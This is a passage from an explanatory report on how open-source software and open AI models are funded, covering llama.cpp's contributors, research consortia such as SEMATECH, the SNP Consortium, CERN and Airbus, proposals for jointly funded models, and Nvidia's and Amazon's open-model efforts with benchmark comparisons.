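The $8.8 trillion is the cost if every company had to rewrite every package it used, without sharing the result. It is about 2,100 times the cost of rebuilding the software once, mainly because so many companies use the same packages. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the study concluded that they would have to spend three and a half times as much if open-source software did not exist.

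Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, argues that if open-source software disappeared, companies would not each rebuild it, because some would rebuild it and sell it to the rest. An appendix to "The Value of Open Source Software" considers a similar case, in which one firm rebuilds each package and charges for it, and arrives at only $177 million. On that figure, companies would spend almost nothing extra. Whitacre also notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored the research behind "The Value of Open Source Software".

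The objection to the $8.8 trillion estimate is sound, but $177 million is not a convincing replacement. A firm that spent $4.15 billion rebuilding the software would need to collect $177 million a year for more than two decades to recover its money. The true value to users is probably far from both figures. A company would rarely pay more for a package than writing its own would cost, so the $8.8 trillion is better read as a rough ceiling on what users would pay for the existing code.

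Even the cost of rebuilding is uncertain. The study used a standard formula that estimates the labour needed to write code from the number of lines, adjusted for complexity. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that such methods ignore maintenance and non-technical work. The estimate therefore leaves out the kind of work whose neglect led to Heartbleed.

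OpenSSL received only $2,000 a year in donations, even though much of the internet's commerce depended on it. This suggests that companies may not pay more towards open-source software, or towards open models, although the study is often used to argue that they should. The $4.15 billion figure is more useful for comparison. It equals about two years' spending on the model programme, but contributors built the software over decades, in pieces small enough for one company or person to afford.

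### Who keeps llama.cpp running

The same funding pattern appears in the software for running open models. In March 2023, Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp so that Meta's LLaMA model would run on an ordinary computer without an expensive graphics chip. The program stores the model's weights less precisely, so they take up less memory. Many popular programs for running models at home, including Ollama and LM Studio, depend on llama.cpp.

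Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined the 7,681 sets of changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. They used email addresses and public profiles to identify who wrote each set, and the changed files to determine its purpose. The share written by independent developers fell from about 65% in the early months to about 30% by 2026, as company staff and the project's core team did more of the work.

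Intel, Qualcomm, Huawei and other hardware makers contributed to llama.cpp because, as with Linux, they gain customers when it runs well on their chips. Code for a typical family of chips received 40 sets of changes, compared with 5 for a typical family of models. Some companies, however, did less than their position would suggest. The code for Nvidia's chips received the most changes, about 800, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of them. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mostly added thin layers that let their chips use the code written for Nvidia's.

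Model developers contributed little of the code that runs their own models. Among the 69 model families with at least five sets of changes, the typical developer contributed none. Developers made 6.7% of these changes in total, while the core team made 34.4% and people whose employers Lee and colleagues could not identify made 30.2%. A company that releases its model's weights can expect someone else to write the code that runs them. These figures count accepted changes regardless of size, so they measure effort only roughly, but the gap between chip makers and model developers is too wide for that to explain.

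The core team needed a steady income. Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in June 2023 with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The company had no clear business model, and in February 2026 the team joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. The code remains open under the same licence, but one company now employs the people who do much of its upkeep. Hugging Face benefits when more people download and run models from its site, so it has a reason to keep paying them.

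Lee and colleagues worry that this gives Hugging Face too much influence over which models are easy to find and use. They propose that public bodies fund such tools, and that developers of large open models supply tested code for running them on more than one kind of chip. The second proposal would make developers do work they now leave to others, although it could also discourage small developers from releasing models. A model consortium should budget for a few engineers to work on the software that runs its models, because voluntary help from other companies is unreliable.

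### Why models are harder to build from small contributions

Linux grew out of small contributions that stayed useful. A driver written ten years ago may still work today with modest upkeep, and a new contributor can add to it instead of starting again. A model's weights, by contrast, come from one very large computation. Developers can adapt an open model for their own purposes, but their separate adaptations don't readily combine into a better model the way improvements to the Linux kernel combine into a better kernel. To make a much stronger model, somebody usually has to pay for another large training run.

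A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose contributors add work worth g each year, and a fraction r of the value of earlier work survives from one year to the next. After many years, the value of everything they have built, measured just after each year's contribution, settles at

S = g ÷ (1 − r)

If contributors add $100 million a year to software that keeps 90% of its value each year, the stock eventually levels off at $1 billion. A model loses value much faster, since free models currently match the best closed ones after four to six months. If a consortium's model lost half its value every five months, about 19% would remain after a year, and the same $100 million a year would maintain a stock worth $123 million. Even that estimate is optimistic, because $100 million towards a $2 billion programme might buy nothing usable.

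Software also needs maintenance. The Linux Foundation reports that the Linux kernel's developers issue about 13 security notices a day. But people can do this work continuously and in small amounts, and stopping for a month doesn't destroy what they have already built.

The strongest reply to this comparison is that a model is only one product of a larger effort, and the training data, code and evaluation tools can outlast it. Lee and colleagues cite research which found that model files change little after release, while the tools and communities around them carry on from one model to the next. For example, llama.cpp began with support for LLaMA alone and had added 104 model families by early 2026. Few people still use the original LLaMA, but the work that went into running it helped support later models.

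AI companies that compete on models already share open-source tools. The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after software for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reports that it grew from three projects to ten in less than a year, with new contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba. Two of the new projects help developers run the simulated computers in which they train agents. OpenAI contributed a common format for sending requests to models, based on its own, which makes it easier for customers to switch to or from OpenAI.

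Zemlin describes a standard set of components for building AI systems: PyTorch for training models, Ray for spreading work across machines, Kubernetes for managing those machines, and the models themselves. The Linux Foundation hosts the first three. Shared funding has therefore worked for almost everything around the model, which supports the reply only in part, because this evidence does not cover the models themselves.

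The reply is strongest for research. Most research computing goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run, and a consortium could publish and reuse the results, though some would go out of date. Computer-generated training data becomes less useful once better models can produce better data, and evaluation tests stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly.

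A consortium that built up good data, code and tests could therefore make each new model more cheaply than a newcomer. It would still have to rent chips for each one. The $250 million final training run in the earlier example costs nearly twice what the Linux Foundation collects in dues and donations in a year.

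## Funding histories of research consortia with large upfront costs

Companies and governments have sometimes shared the cost of research that needed a lot of money before it produced anything. American chipmakers jointly funded SEMATECH to develop better ways to manufacture chips, and drug companies jointly funded the SNP Consortium to produce a free map of human genetic variation. European governments jointly funded the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Advocates of a jointly funded AI model now call for a "CERN for AI" or an "Airbus for AI."

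### SEMATECH: rival chipmakers with matching defence money

In the early 1980s, Japanese chipmakers took a growing share of the world market from American ones. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by forming SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988. The Defense Department, worried about depending on foreign chips, matched the companies' contributions with up to $100 million a year. That gave the consortium about $200 million a year.

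*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of membership in SEMATECH, the semiconductor consortium. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and members remained free to do their own research.

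At first, SEMATECH licensed its results only to members for two years. Equipment makers that developed machines with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. Outsiders and the equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the one-year rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. That lead would be long enough for the fifty firms in the earlier example, which needed 4.8 months, but a chip-making machine stays useful for much longer than an AI model.

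SEMATECH also shifted its spending towards projects with equipment makers, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes towards giving grants to suppliers.

### What SEMATECH did to its members' own research

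Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or only to do the same research more cheaply. Under what they call the commitment hypothesis, companies use a consortium to fund work that each would neglect on its own because rivals would benefit too, so their total research spending should rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, the consortium does once what each member would otherwise have done separately, so total spending should fall.

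The study used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, to compare research spending as a share of sales. It controlled for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales, which supports the sharing hypothesis. A fall of 1.4 points on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion comes to about $300 million a year. Estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

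Their model also shows how much duplication this implies. Suppose that fourteen equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the money. The pool is then worth 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar in the pool replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total research spending, including its dues, falls by

28θ − 1 percent of sales

A fall of 1.4% requires θ to be about 0.086, so each dollar in the pool replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all fourteen. Without the government's half, a member would have saved 1.2% of sales for dues of 1%, making membership barely worthwhile.

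These figures rest on weak estimates. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and a fall printed as 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their own estimates were also imprecise and varied with the companies and years included. Overall, they think the data suggest that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' research spending.

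The two pairs of economists also disagree about what such a fall would mean for public funding. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies need no subsidy to avoid duplicating each other's work, since avoiding it already saves them money. Flamm and Wang reply that sharing early research can make affordable later projects that no company would otherwise have started, and that the benefit to society can exceed what the companies earn.

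The members' later behaviour is better evidence than either set of estimates. Public funding ended in 1996, and the companies then paid more than they had before. SEMATECH, which had turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988, also began to admit foreign companies, and it lasted until a public university in New York State absorbed it in 2015. The consortium may have needed government money to start, but it was able to continue without it.

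### The SNP Consortium: a free map that rivals paid for

In April 1999, ten drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and Glaxo Wellcome, joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to pay for a map of the places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and to give it away. Researchers can use a map of these places, called single nucleotide polymorphisms or SNPs, to look for differences that affect a person's risk of a disease or response to a drug.

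The SNP Consortium (1999) budgeted $44 million over two years. Each company paid $3 million and the Wellcome Trust paid $14 million, or 32%. That is close to the share that fundraisers try to secure before they announce a campaign. The companies could withdraw only if the project underperformed. The consortium hired five established research centres to do all its laboratory work. It set quarterly targets for the centres that searched for SNPs, and could move work away from a centre that missed them to another.

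Members received the data at the same time as everyone else, so the consortium offered them none of the privileges that SEMATECH gave its members. Companies still had three reasons to pay.

The first reason to pool funding was cost. Glaxo estimated that a reasonable first map alone would cost about $250 million, according to *New Paradigms in Industry* (2003) by Michael Morgan, who worked for the Wellcome Trust and helped set up the consortium. Every large drug company would have needed the same map, so working separately, they would have paid for the same work many times over.

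Companies also feared that somebody else would own the map. During the 1990s, small biotechnology firms had begun to patent pieces of human DNA in bulk, and *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how drug companies responded. In 1993, SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay $125 million for exclusive access to one firm's collection. Merck instead paid university researchers in 1994 to publish similar data before anyone could patent it. In 1997, Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in a French firm that planned to build private databases of SNPs and patent the valuable ones. SmithKline Beecham was among the ten companies that paid for the free map in 1999. Sturdy concludes that these companies acted to protect their own position, not out of public spirit.

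The third reason was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Morgan recalls that large companies sharing the data only among themselves could have got into legal trouble, particularly in the United States.

The consortium filed patent applications solely to establish that it had found each SNP first, and released the data once it had located the SNPs on the genome. Publishing the map was not enough to keep it free, because someone else might have patented the data and sold it back to the companies that paid for it.

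The project far exceeded its target of 150,000 mapped SNPs. Morgan puts the number at 1.25 million or more, and *Openness as infrastructure* reports that the consortium eventually released 1.8 million at a total cost of just over $50 million. Comparing that cost with Glaxo's $250 million exaggerates the savings from cooperation, because the consortium planned to locate three-quarters of its SNPs by matching them against the draft human genome, which governments and the Wellcome Trust were already paying for.

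A drug company could still have saved its $3 million by leaving the others to pay, but the sum was small, private ownership of the map was an imminent threat, and the companies would compete later over the drugs they developed with it. A company that depends on a few closed AI models has a similar reason to pay for an open one. The threat is weaker for now, because other companies already give away good models, and an AI consortium's bill would be much larger.

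### CERN: dues set by treaty

CERN builds and runs particle accelerators near Geneva that are too expensive for most countries to build alone. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's founding treaty, bases each member government's contribution on its national income. The members update these shares every three years. CERN lists total member contributions of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, and four of the 25 members (Germany, Britain, France and Italy) pay 58% of that.

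The treaty addresses several problems that theory predicts. It could come into force only once seven countries, including Switzerland, had ratified it and together accounted for at least 75% of the planned contributions, so no country had to worry about paying for a laboratory that too few others supported. Countries that join late must pay towards the equipment the others have already bought, which removes much of the advantage of waiting. A country that owes more than about two years' contributions loses its vote. No member could give notice to leave during the first seven years, and a departure now takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice.

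CERN's results must be "published or otherwise made generally available", so countries that pay nothing can still read them. But those countries get no vote on which machines CERN builds, and their companies and physicists have a weaker claim to its contracts and jobs, which helps to explain why governments keep paying. Leaving a treaty is also politically awkward, whereas a company can quit a consortium without much explanation.

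### Airbus: state loans for a commercial product

France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner together, because no European manufacturer could compete with Boeing on its own. Britain withdrew in 1969. The French and West German governments went ahead, and their manufacturers formed Airbus in 1970. A Spanish company joined the next year, and British Aerospace returned with a 20% share in 1979.

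Each government lent its own country's manufacturer money to develop new Airbus aircraft, and the manufacturer repaid the loans from sales. Britain, for example, lent £250 million for the A320 in 1984 and £530 million for the A380 in 2000. If an aircraft sold badly, the government could lose much of its money. The manufacturers owned the designs and divided the work between their countries. In 2001 they combined their Airbus businesses into one company.

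Airbus became Boeing's equal, but its history provides little evidence about how to fund a product that is given away. Airlines had to buy the aircraft, and the income repaid many of the loans. Its partners also stopped competing with each other in large airliners, which rival AI companies are unlikely to do. The aid also led to a trade dispute, in which the United States complained to the World Trade Organization and in 2019 won the right to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European exports a year.

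### What the survivors had in common

| | Members | Money | How they shared the cost | Who could use the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | 14 American chipmakers at first | About $200 million a year, half of it public | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million | Members first, then others | Outlived its public funding by almost twenty years |
| SNP Consortium | 10 drug companies at first, and the Wellcome Trust | $44 million planned over two years | $3 million per company, $14 million from the Trust | Everyone at the same time | Exceeded its target and finished |
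| CERN | 25 countries in 2026 | 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026 | By national income | Everyone | Still running after more than seventy years |
| Airbus | Manufacturers from four countries, with their governments | Large loans for each new aircraft | Each government funded its own manufacturer | The manufacturers, which sold the aircraft | Became a profitable company |

Rivals could share what the two company consortia produced because members used it to make competing products and did not sell it directly. An AI model is this kind of input for a bank or a carmaker, but not for a company that sells access to models.

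Members also committed for longer than a year. SEMATECH required two years' notice to leave, the drug companies signed up for the whole project, and CERN's members are bound by treaty. The Linux Foundation's members, by contrast, can leave at the end of any year. A team training models needs several years of secure funding to attract researchers and learn from its failures, even though training a model takes less time than building an accelerator.

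A government or charity provided between a third and all of the initial money for the three research projects, and governments took much of the early risk at Airbus. This outside money lowered each company's bill, and Russo reports in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the Wellcome Trust's $14 million also helped attract the ten drug companies.

A stable technical goal also seems to have helped, though the evidence is weaker. The SNP Consortium could measure its progress towards a fixed number, and CERN's members must approve changes to a major programme by a two-thirds majority. SEMATECH changed its goal and lost three members, but survived. An AI consortium would find this condition the hardest to meet, because what counts as "close to the frontier" changes every few months.

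All four cases are successes, which makes it hard to tell which features mattered. Failed consortia often collapse before they hire anyone, and few people study them. If most of the failures also had binding dues and public money, those features would explain little. One failure that did attract attention was US Memories, a joint venture in SEMATECH's industry. Seven American companies proposed it in 1989, planning to spend about $1 billion on making memory chips. Computer makers had complained about shortages, but chip prices fell while the organisers sought investors, and most of the computer makers declined to invest. The venture collapsed in January 1990. Companies that can already download a good model might likewise decline to fund a consortium.

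### Antitrust limits on joint work

SEMATECH and the SNP Consortium both had to consider antitrust law. The United States made joint research easier with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Flamm and Wang describe as a partial exemption for consortia that register with the government. Courts must weigh a registered venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and a venture that loses a case generally pays actual damages instead of triple damages. The European Union has a similar exemption, but competitors qualify automatically only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Groups above that limit may still cooperate if they can justify it case by case.

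An open-model consortium would be legally safest if it released its weights to everyone at once and left members free to build competing models and set their own prices. Lawyers would worry more if members agreed to delay rival releases, stop developing their own models, or fix what they charged for running the shared one. A group of banks, hospitals and carmakers that bought a model together would raise fewer concerns than a group of the leading AI developers.

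These rules make it harder to reward members. Early access and lower licence fees disadvantage competitors outside the group, which becomes a bigger legal problem as the members' share of the market grows. SEMATECH's early privileges show that the law does not rule out such rewards. The SNP Consortium could avoid the problem by offering no rewards because its members wanted the map enough to pay for it without them.

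### The "Airbus for AI" plan

In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with substantial resources) would set up with private companies. The laboratory would pretrain a family of base models (models before post-training) and make them freely available for universities, national laboratories and companies such as Mistral and Cohere to adapt for particular uses. The article gives no budget, list of member countries or rule for dividing the cost.

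Like the drug companies, AI companies would share an expensive input, in this case a pretrained model, and compete over what they made from it. Taylor and Tan estimate that participating companies could move up to 70% of their pretraining budgets to post-training and distribution. But a company would save nearly as much by downloading the finished model without joining.

The comparison with Airbus is weakest on money. European governments could expect some of their loans back because Airbus sold aircraft, sometimes for decades after launching a design. A laboratory that gave its models away would need permanent grants. If it instead charged hosting companies 30% of their revenue from a model, they would need to earn about $1.3 billion a year from that model for the laboratory to repay an interest-free loan of $2 billion in five years. Few models stay competitive for more than a year.

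Despite its name, the plan needs funding like CERN's. Airbus's history does show that two determined governments can keep a project going after a third leaves. To repeat that, the organisers would need to find at least two governments willing to pay most of the cost.

### The plan for mid-sized economies

An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, suggests that countries share the cost of training a model and then each run it on their own machines. Countries would keep control of sensitive data and not depend on American or Chinese companies that could cut them off. The essay names CERN, Airbus and the fusion-energy project ITER as precedents. Like Taylor and Tan, it sets no budget or dues, and it names no founding members.

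The essay makes a reasonable case that these countries have enough computing power for a large training run. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of Jupiter for about six and a half months, or 100,000 chips for about seven weeks. Experiments and other research computing would bring the total to seven to sixteen months on the 100,000 chips. Newer chips would be faster, but scientists and companies also expect to use these machines.

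*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that pooled computing power would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that staying competitive would probably take much more investment.

Governments could afford the dues. The table applies CERN's scale for 2026 to a $2 billion programme.

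| Country | Share of CERN's budget | Contribution to CERN, 2026 | Same share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 252 million francs | $409 million |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 186 million francs | $301 million |
| France | 13.0% | 160 million francs | $259 million |
| Italy | 9.6% | 119 million francs | $193 million |
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 47 million francs | $75 million |
| Estonia | 0.2% | 2 million francs | $3 million |

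If countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea joined, each member's share would be smaller. If Germany left, the other members' dues would have to rise by 26% to keep the same budget.

Speed is a more serious obstacle than money. European governments signed the agreement that set up CERN's provisional council in February 1952, and the permanent treaty came into force 31 months later. An accelerator that arrives two years late can still do new physics, but a model planned for today's frontier would be far behind by then. The essay therefore calls for more agile governance than earlier projects had. ITER, its third precedent, shows how long delays can become without it. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and research is not due to begin until 2034. They mostly contribute parts they build themselves, an arrangement the essay also recommends for AI. Contributions of chip time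 or data might be easier to combine than reactor parts, but the laboratory would still need enough cash to hire its own team.

The essay also does not specify whether anyone outside the partnership could download the model. It mentions licensing as one way to share costs and benefits, which suggests that members might keep some control. Keeping the weights private would give countries a clear reason to join, because a public release would give non-members most of the same independence from foreign suppliers. CERN publishes its results and still collects dues, but its members also help decide what the laboratory does next. An open-model partnership would have to offer something similar, such as a vote on which languages and public services each new model should handle well.

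## Open models paid for by pools, governments and single sponsors so far

Governments, universities and donors have paid for several open models. These are often more open than anything a company releases, but none used more than about a sixteenth of 10^26 operations in training. The strongest American open model so far came from Amazon, which paid for it alone.

### What each project cost and achieved

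Some developers publish how many operations their training took. For the others, a common rule of thumb gives a good estimate, because training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (fragment of text) that the model reads:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. At the middle price used earlier, $250 million for 10^26 operations, that run would cost about $16 million.

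The last column of the table compares each model with closed models of its time. Two of the tests used are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates.

| Project | Who paid | Budget or compute | Openness | Against closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | French public research bodies, with volunteers' time | Chip time worth about €3 million; 3.9 × 10^23 operations | Weights, code and part of the data; the licence forbids some uses | About 30% on MMLU; OpenAI's best model 57% |
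| OpenEuroLLM, since February 2025 | The EU and 20 partner organisations | €37.4 million over three years, plus time on public supercomputers | Aims to be fully open | Only small reference models in its first year |
| Apertus, September 2025 | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | 6.3 × 10^24 operations | Fully open | About 70% on MMLU; GPT-4 had scored 86% in March 2023 |
| Marin 32B, October 2025 | Stanford and other researchers, with chip time from Google | 1.2 × 10^24 operations | Fully open, with a public log of experiments | Comparable to open models of its size, far below GPT-5 |
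| OLMo 3 32B, November 2025 | Ai2, with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia | $152 million award for the wider project; 1.2 × 10^24 operations | Fully open | About 58% on GPQA; Gemini 3 Pro 92% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | Nvidia | Undisclosed | Weights, recipe and much of the data | 4% on the coding test DeepSWE; GPT-5.5 69% |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Amazon | Undisclosed | Open-weight, with a revenue-share licence | 65% on Amazon's own coding test; Claude Opus 5.5 85% |

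BLOOM came closest to being built by a pool of volunteers. More than 1,000 researchers developed it in a year-long workshop called BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated. France lent them 384 chips on a public supercomputer near Paris for about three and a half months, but the workshop had no budget for a successor. In tests by Stanford researchers, BLOOM scored 30% on MMLU, an English exam on which random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's original GPT-3, trained two years earlier with about a fifth fewer operations, scored 42%. BLOOM's training covered 46 languages, which explains part of the gap.

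ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss federal universities, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They left out web pages whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect them, and included text in more than 1,000 languages. These choices may have made Apertus less capable, since Meta's Llama 3.1 70B used about the same amount of training computation a year earlier and scored above 80% on MMLU. The choices also gave Switzerland a model that public bodies can inspect and use with fewer legal worries.

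The $152 million award went to Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. The NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, much of it in equipment. Spread over five years, the award comes to about $30 million a year, or 1.5% of the $2 billion programme used as an example so far. The project's page, *NSF OMAI*, lists research the award has paid for, including models that analyse video, a family of coding agents, and Olmo Hybrid, a small language model that combines two designs to learn more from the same data and computing power. Ai2 estimated that its largest OLMo 3 model would cost $2.75 million to train at $2 per chip-hour. Applying the rule of thumb at the middle price gives almost the same figure, $2.9 million.

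Marin is even more open than OLMo, because its researchers publish their experiments as they run them, including the failures. OpenEuroLLM has more partners than either and has to serve all 24 official EU languages. If its 20 partners split the budget equally, each would get about €620,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers.

Together, the five publicly or charitably supported projects cost roughly $220 million over several years. That total includes only the final training run for Apertus and Marin, but even double the amount would be less than a quarter of the $2 billion programme's budget for one year. We therefore can't tell from these projects whether a public body would succeed with a frontier-scale budget, because none of them has had one.

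### Why a chip seller gives models away

A company that sells chips gains from free models because people buy more chips when models are cheaper. Fortune (2026) made this point about Nvidia in July, when the company joined the public call for open weights.

In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents leading the Nemotron project, gives two reasons for Nvidia's investment in it. The first is that Nvidia needs to know what future models will require of its chips. For example, it has to choose how precisely a chip should store numbers and which model designs it should run fastest. Nvidia's customers learn the answers through expensive experiments and keep many of them secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. Catanzaro calls this work essential to the company's future and says charity is not a motive.

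Nvidia trains models to learn how to design better chips, but it would gain that knowledge even if it never released them. It releases them for Catanzaro's second reason, which is that Nvidia works with companies of every size and can sell more chips as more of them build and use AI. Because Nvidia earns its money from chips rather than the model, it can also publish data and methods that other developers would keep secret. Ai2 has used some of Nvidia's published data to refine OLMo.

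Nvidia would need little extra business to cover the cost. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to NVIDIA, or about $385 billion a year at that rate. In late 2025 it kept 73.4% of its revenue after paying for production. At that margin, a $2 billion programme would pay for itself if it raised sales by

$2 billion ÷ 0.734 ≈ $2.7 billion a year

which is 0.7% of revenue. A bank or a hospital group has no comparable way to earn back the cost of a whole model.

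Nvidia's accounts support Lambert's point that it has a defensive motive because it depends on a few large customers. Its report for the quarter to October 2025 shows that four direct customers provided 61% of its revenue. Some of them probably build machines for other companies, so the figure doesn't show exactly who ends up with the chips. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* describes Nvidia's aim as a world in which countless companies build their own models and buy the chips to run them.

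Open models don't guarantee Nvidia extra sales, since anyone can run them on another company's chips. Nvidia warned investors of this risk in the same quarterly report. It also backs closed developers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it has since offered up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Nvidia profits from almost any form of AI growth, so open models are only one of the things it backs.

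Amazon has similar reasons, but it sells computing time as well as designing chips. It offers Ergo through Bedrock, its service for running models, and has tuned the model for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). One executive, Peter DeSantis, oversees both the models and the chips, as Millward notes. Customers who run Ergo on Amazon's chips don't need Nvidia's for that work, which is the danger Nvidia described to its investors.

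Amazon chose a revenue-share licence, but the fees are probably a minor motive. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Florian Brand doubts that the income could matter to a company of Amazon's size. Amazon gains more if customers who might have used a Chinese model, or Claude, run Ergo on its machines instead.

### Where the $26 billion figure comes from

Many accounts say Nvidia is spending $26 billion on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, for example, describes a five-year plan, citing a filing with the American financial regulator and Wired interviews in which Nvidia executives confirmed it. Lambert has also repeated the figure, attributing it to other reports.

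The number matches the $26 billion of computing capacity that Nvidia had contracted to rent from cloud companies, according to the notes to its accounts for the quarter to 26 October 2025. Nvidia expected to pay $1 billion in the rest of that fiscal year, $6 billion in each of the next two, and the remaining $13 billion after that. It expected to use the capacity for its research and for DGX Cloud, the computing service it offers to others, and the note contains nothing about open models.

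AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* traces the figure to the same contracts, which it says totalled $12.6 billion three months earlier. GfxSpeak reports that they had reached $29 billion by the second quarter of fiscal 2027.

The $26 billion therefore covers rented computing that Nemotron shares with the rest of Nvidia's research and with a commercial service. The cloud companies may also take back some of the capacity or sell it to others, which would lower the bill, but the figure excludes Nemotron's staff and any work on machines that Nvidia owns. Nvidia's budget for open models is unknown, but it could easily be at frontier scale, since a third of the $6 billion due in a peak year would equal the whole $2 billion programme.

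### What the Nemotron Coalition is

Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 to develop open models with other AI companies. It began with eight outside members and had twelve by June, according to Prime Intellect (2026), which had just joined. Later partners include the data company Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike, and two more security firms had joined by December, as 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports.

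Members mainly contribute expertise and data, which saves Nvidia work. Nvidia expected the coding company Cursor to supply tests based on real programming work, LangChain to help models use software tools, and the Indian developer Sarvam to improve the models' performance across languages. Prime Intellect brought more than 2,500 practice environments for reinforcement learning, which it releases under permissive licences. It also sells a service that customises Nemotron models, so a better Nemotron helps its business.

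Mistral has a larger role because it agreed to build the Coalition's first base model with Nvidia, and that model will underlie the Nemotron 4 family. The model is trained on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, so Nvidia supplies the computing power, which is the most expensive part.

The launch announcement sets no membership dues, voting rules or notice period. Nvidia owns the Nemotron name, announces the models and sets their release dates. It has also invested in several members, including Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which gives those companies another reason to cooperate. Members may influence the models through the data and tests they provide, but they have no published right to overrule Nvidia.

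By early December 2026, the Coalition had not released a Nemotron 4 model. NVIDIA announced on 1 December that the first, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. Two other versions will follow, Ultra for harder tasks and Lightning for cheap, routine ones. Meanwhile, NVIDIA had extended its existing Nemotron family, releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra by the summer and more models in October, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*. In November it offered scientists an open chemistry dataset and recipes for training specialised agents, according to NVIDIA.

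Three members released open models of their own in the autumn. Amazon tested all three against Nemotron 3 Ultra when it launched Ergo.

| Model | Developer | Amazon's private software tasks | DeepSWE (coding) | GDPval-AA (professional work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 51.3 | 67.3 | 88.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 39.4 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 26.4 | 42.0 | 81.9 |
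| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 4.1 | 3.7 | 78.7 |

The comparison puts Nvidia at a disadvantage, because Nemotron 3 Ultra is several months older and Amazon ran these tests on competitors' models. Scores near zero can also mean that a model failed to work with the testing software. But Nemotron did almost as badly on an independent leaderboard for automating office work, scoring 3.0 points against Beam's 48.5. It came much closer to Beam on GDPval-AA.

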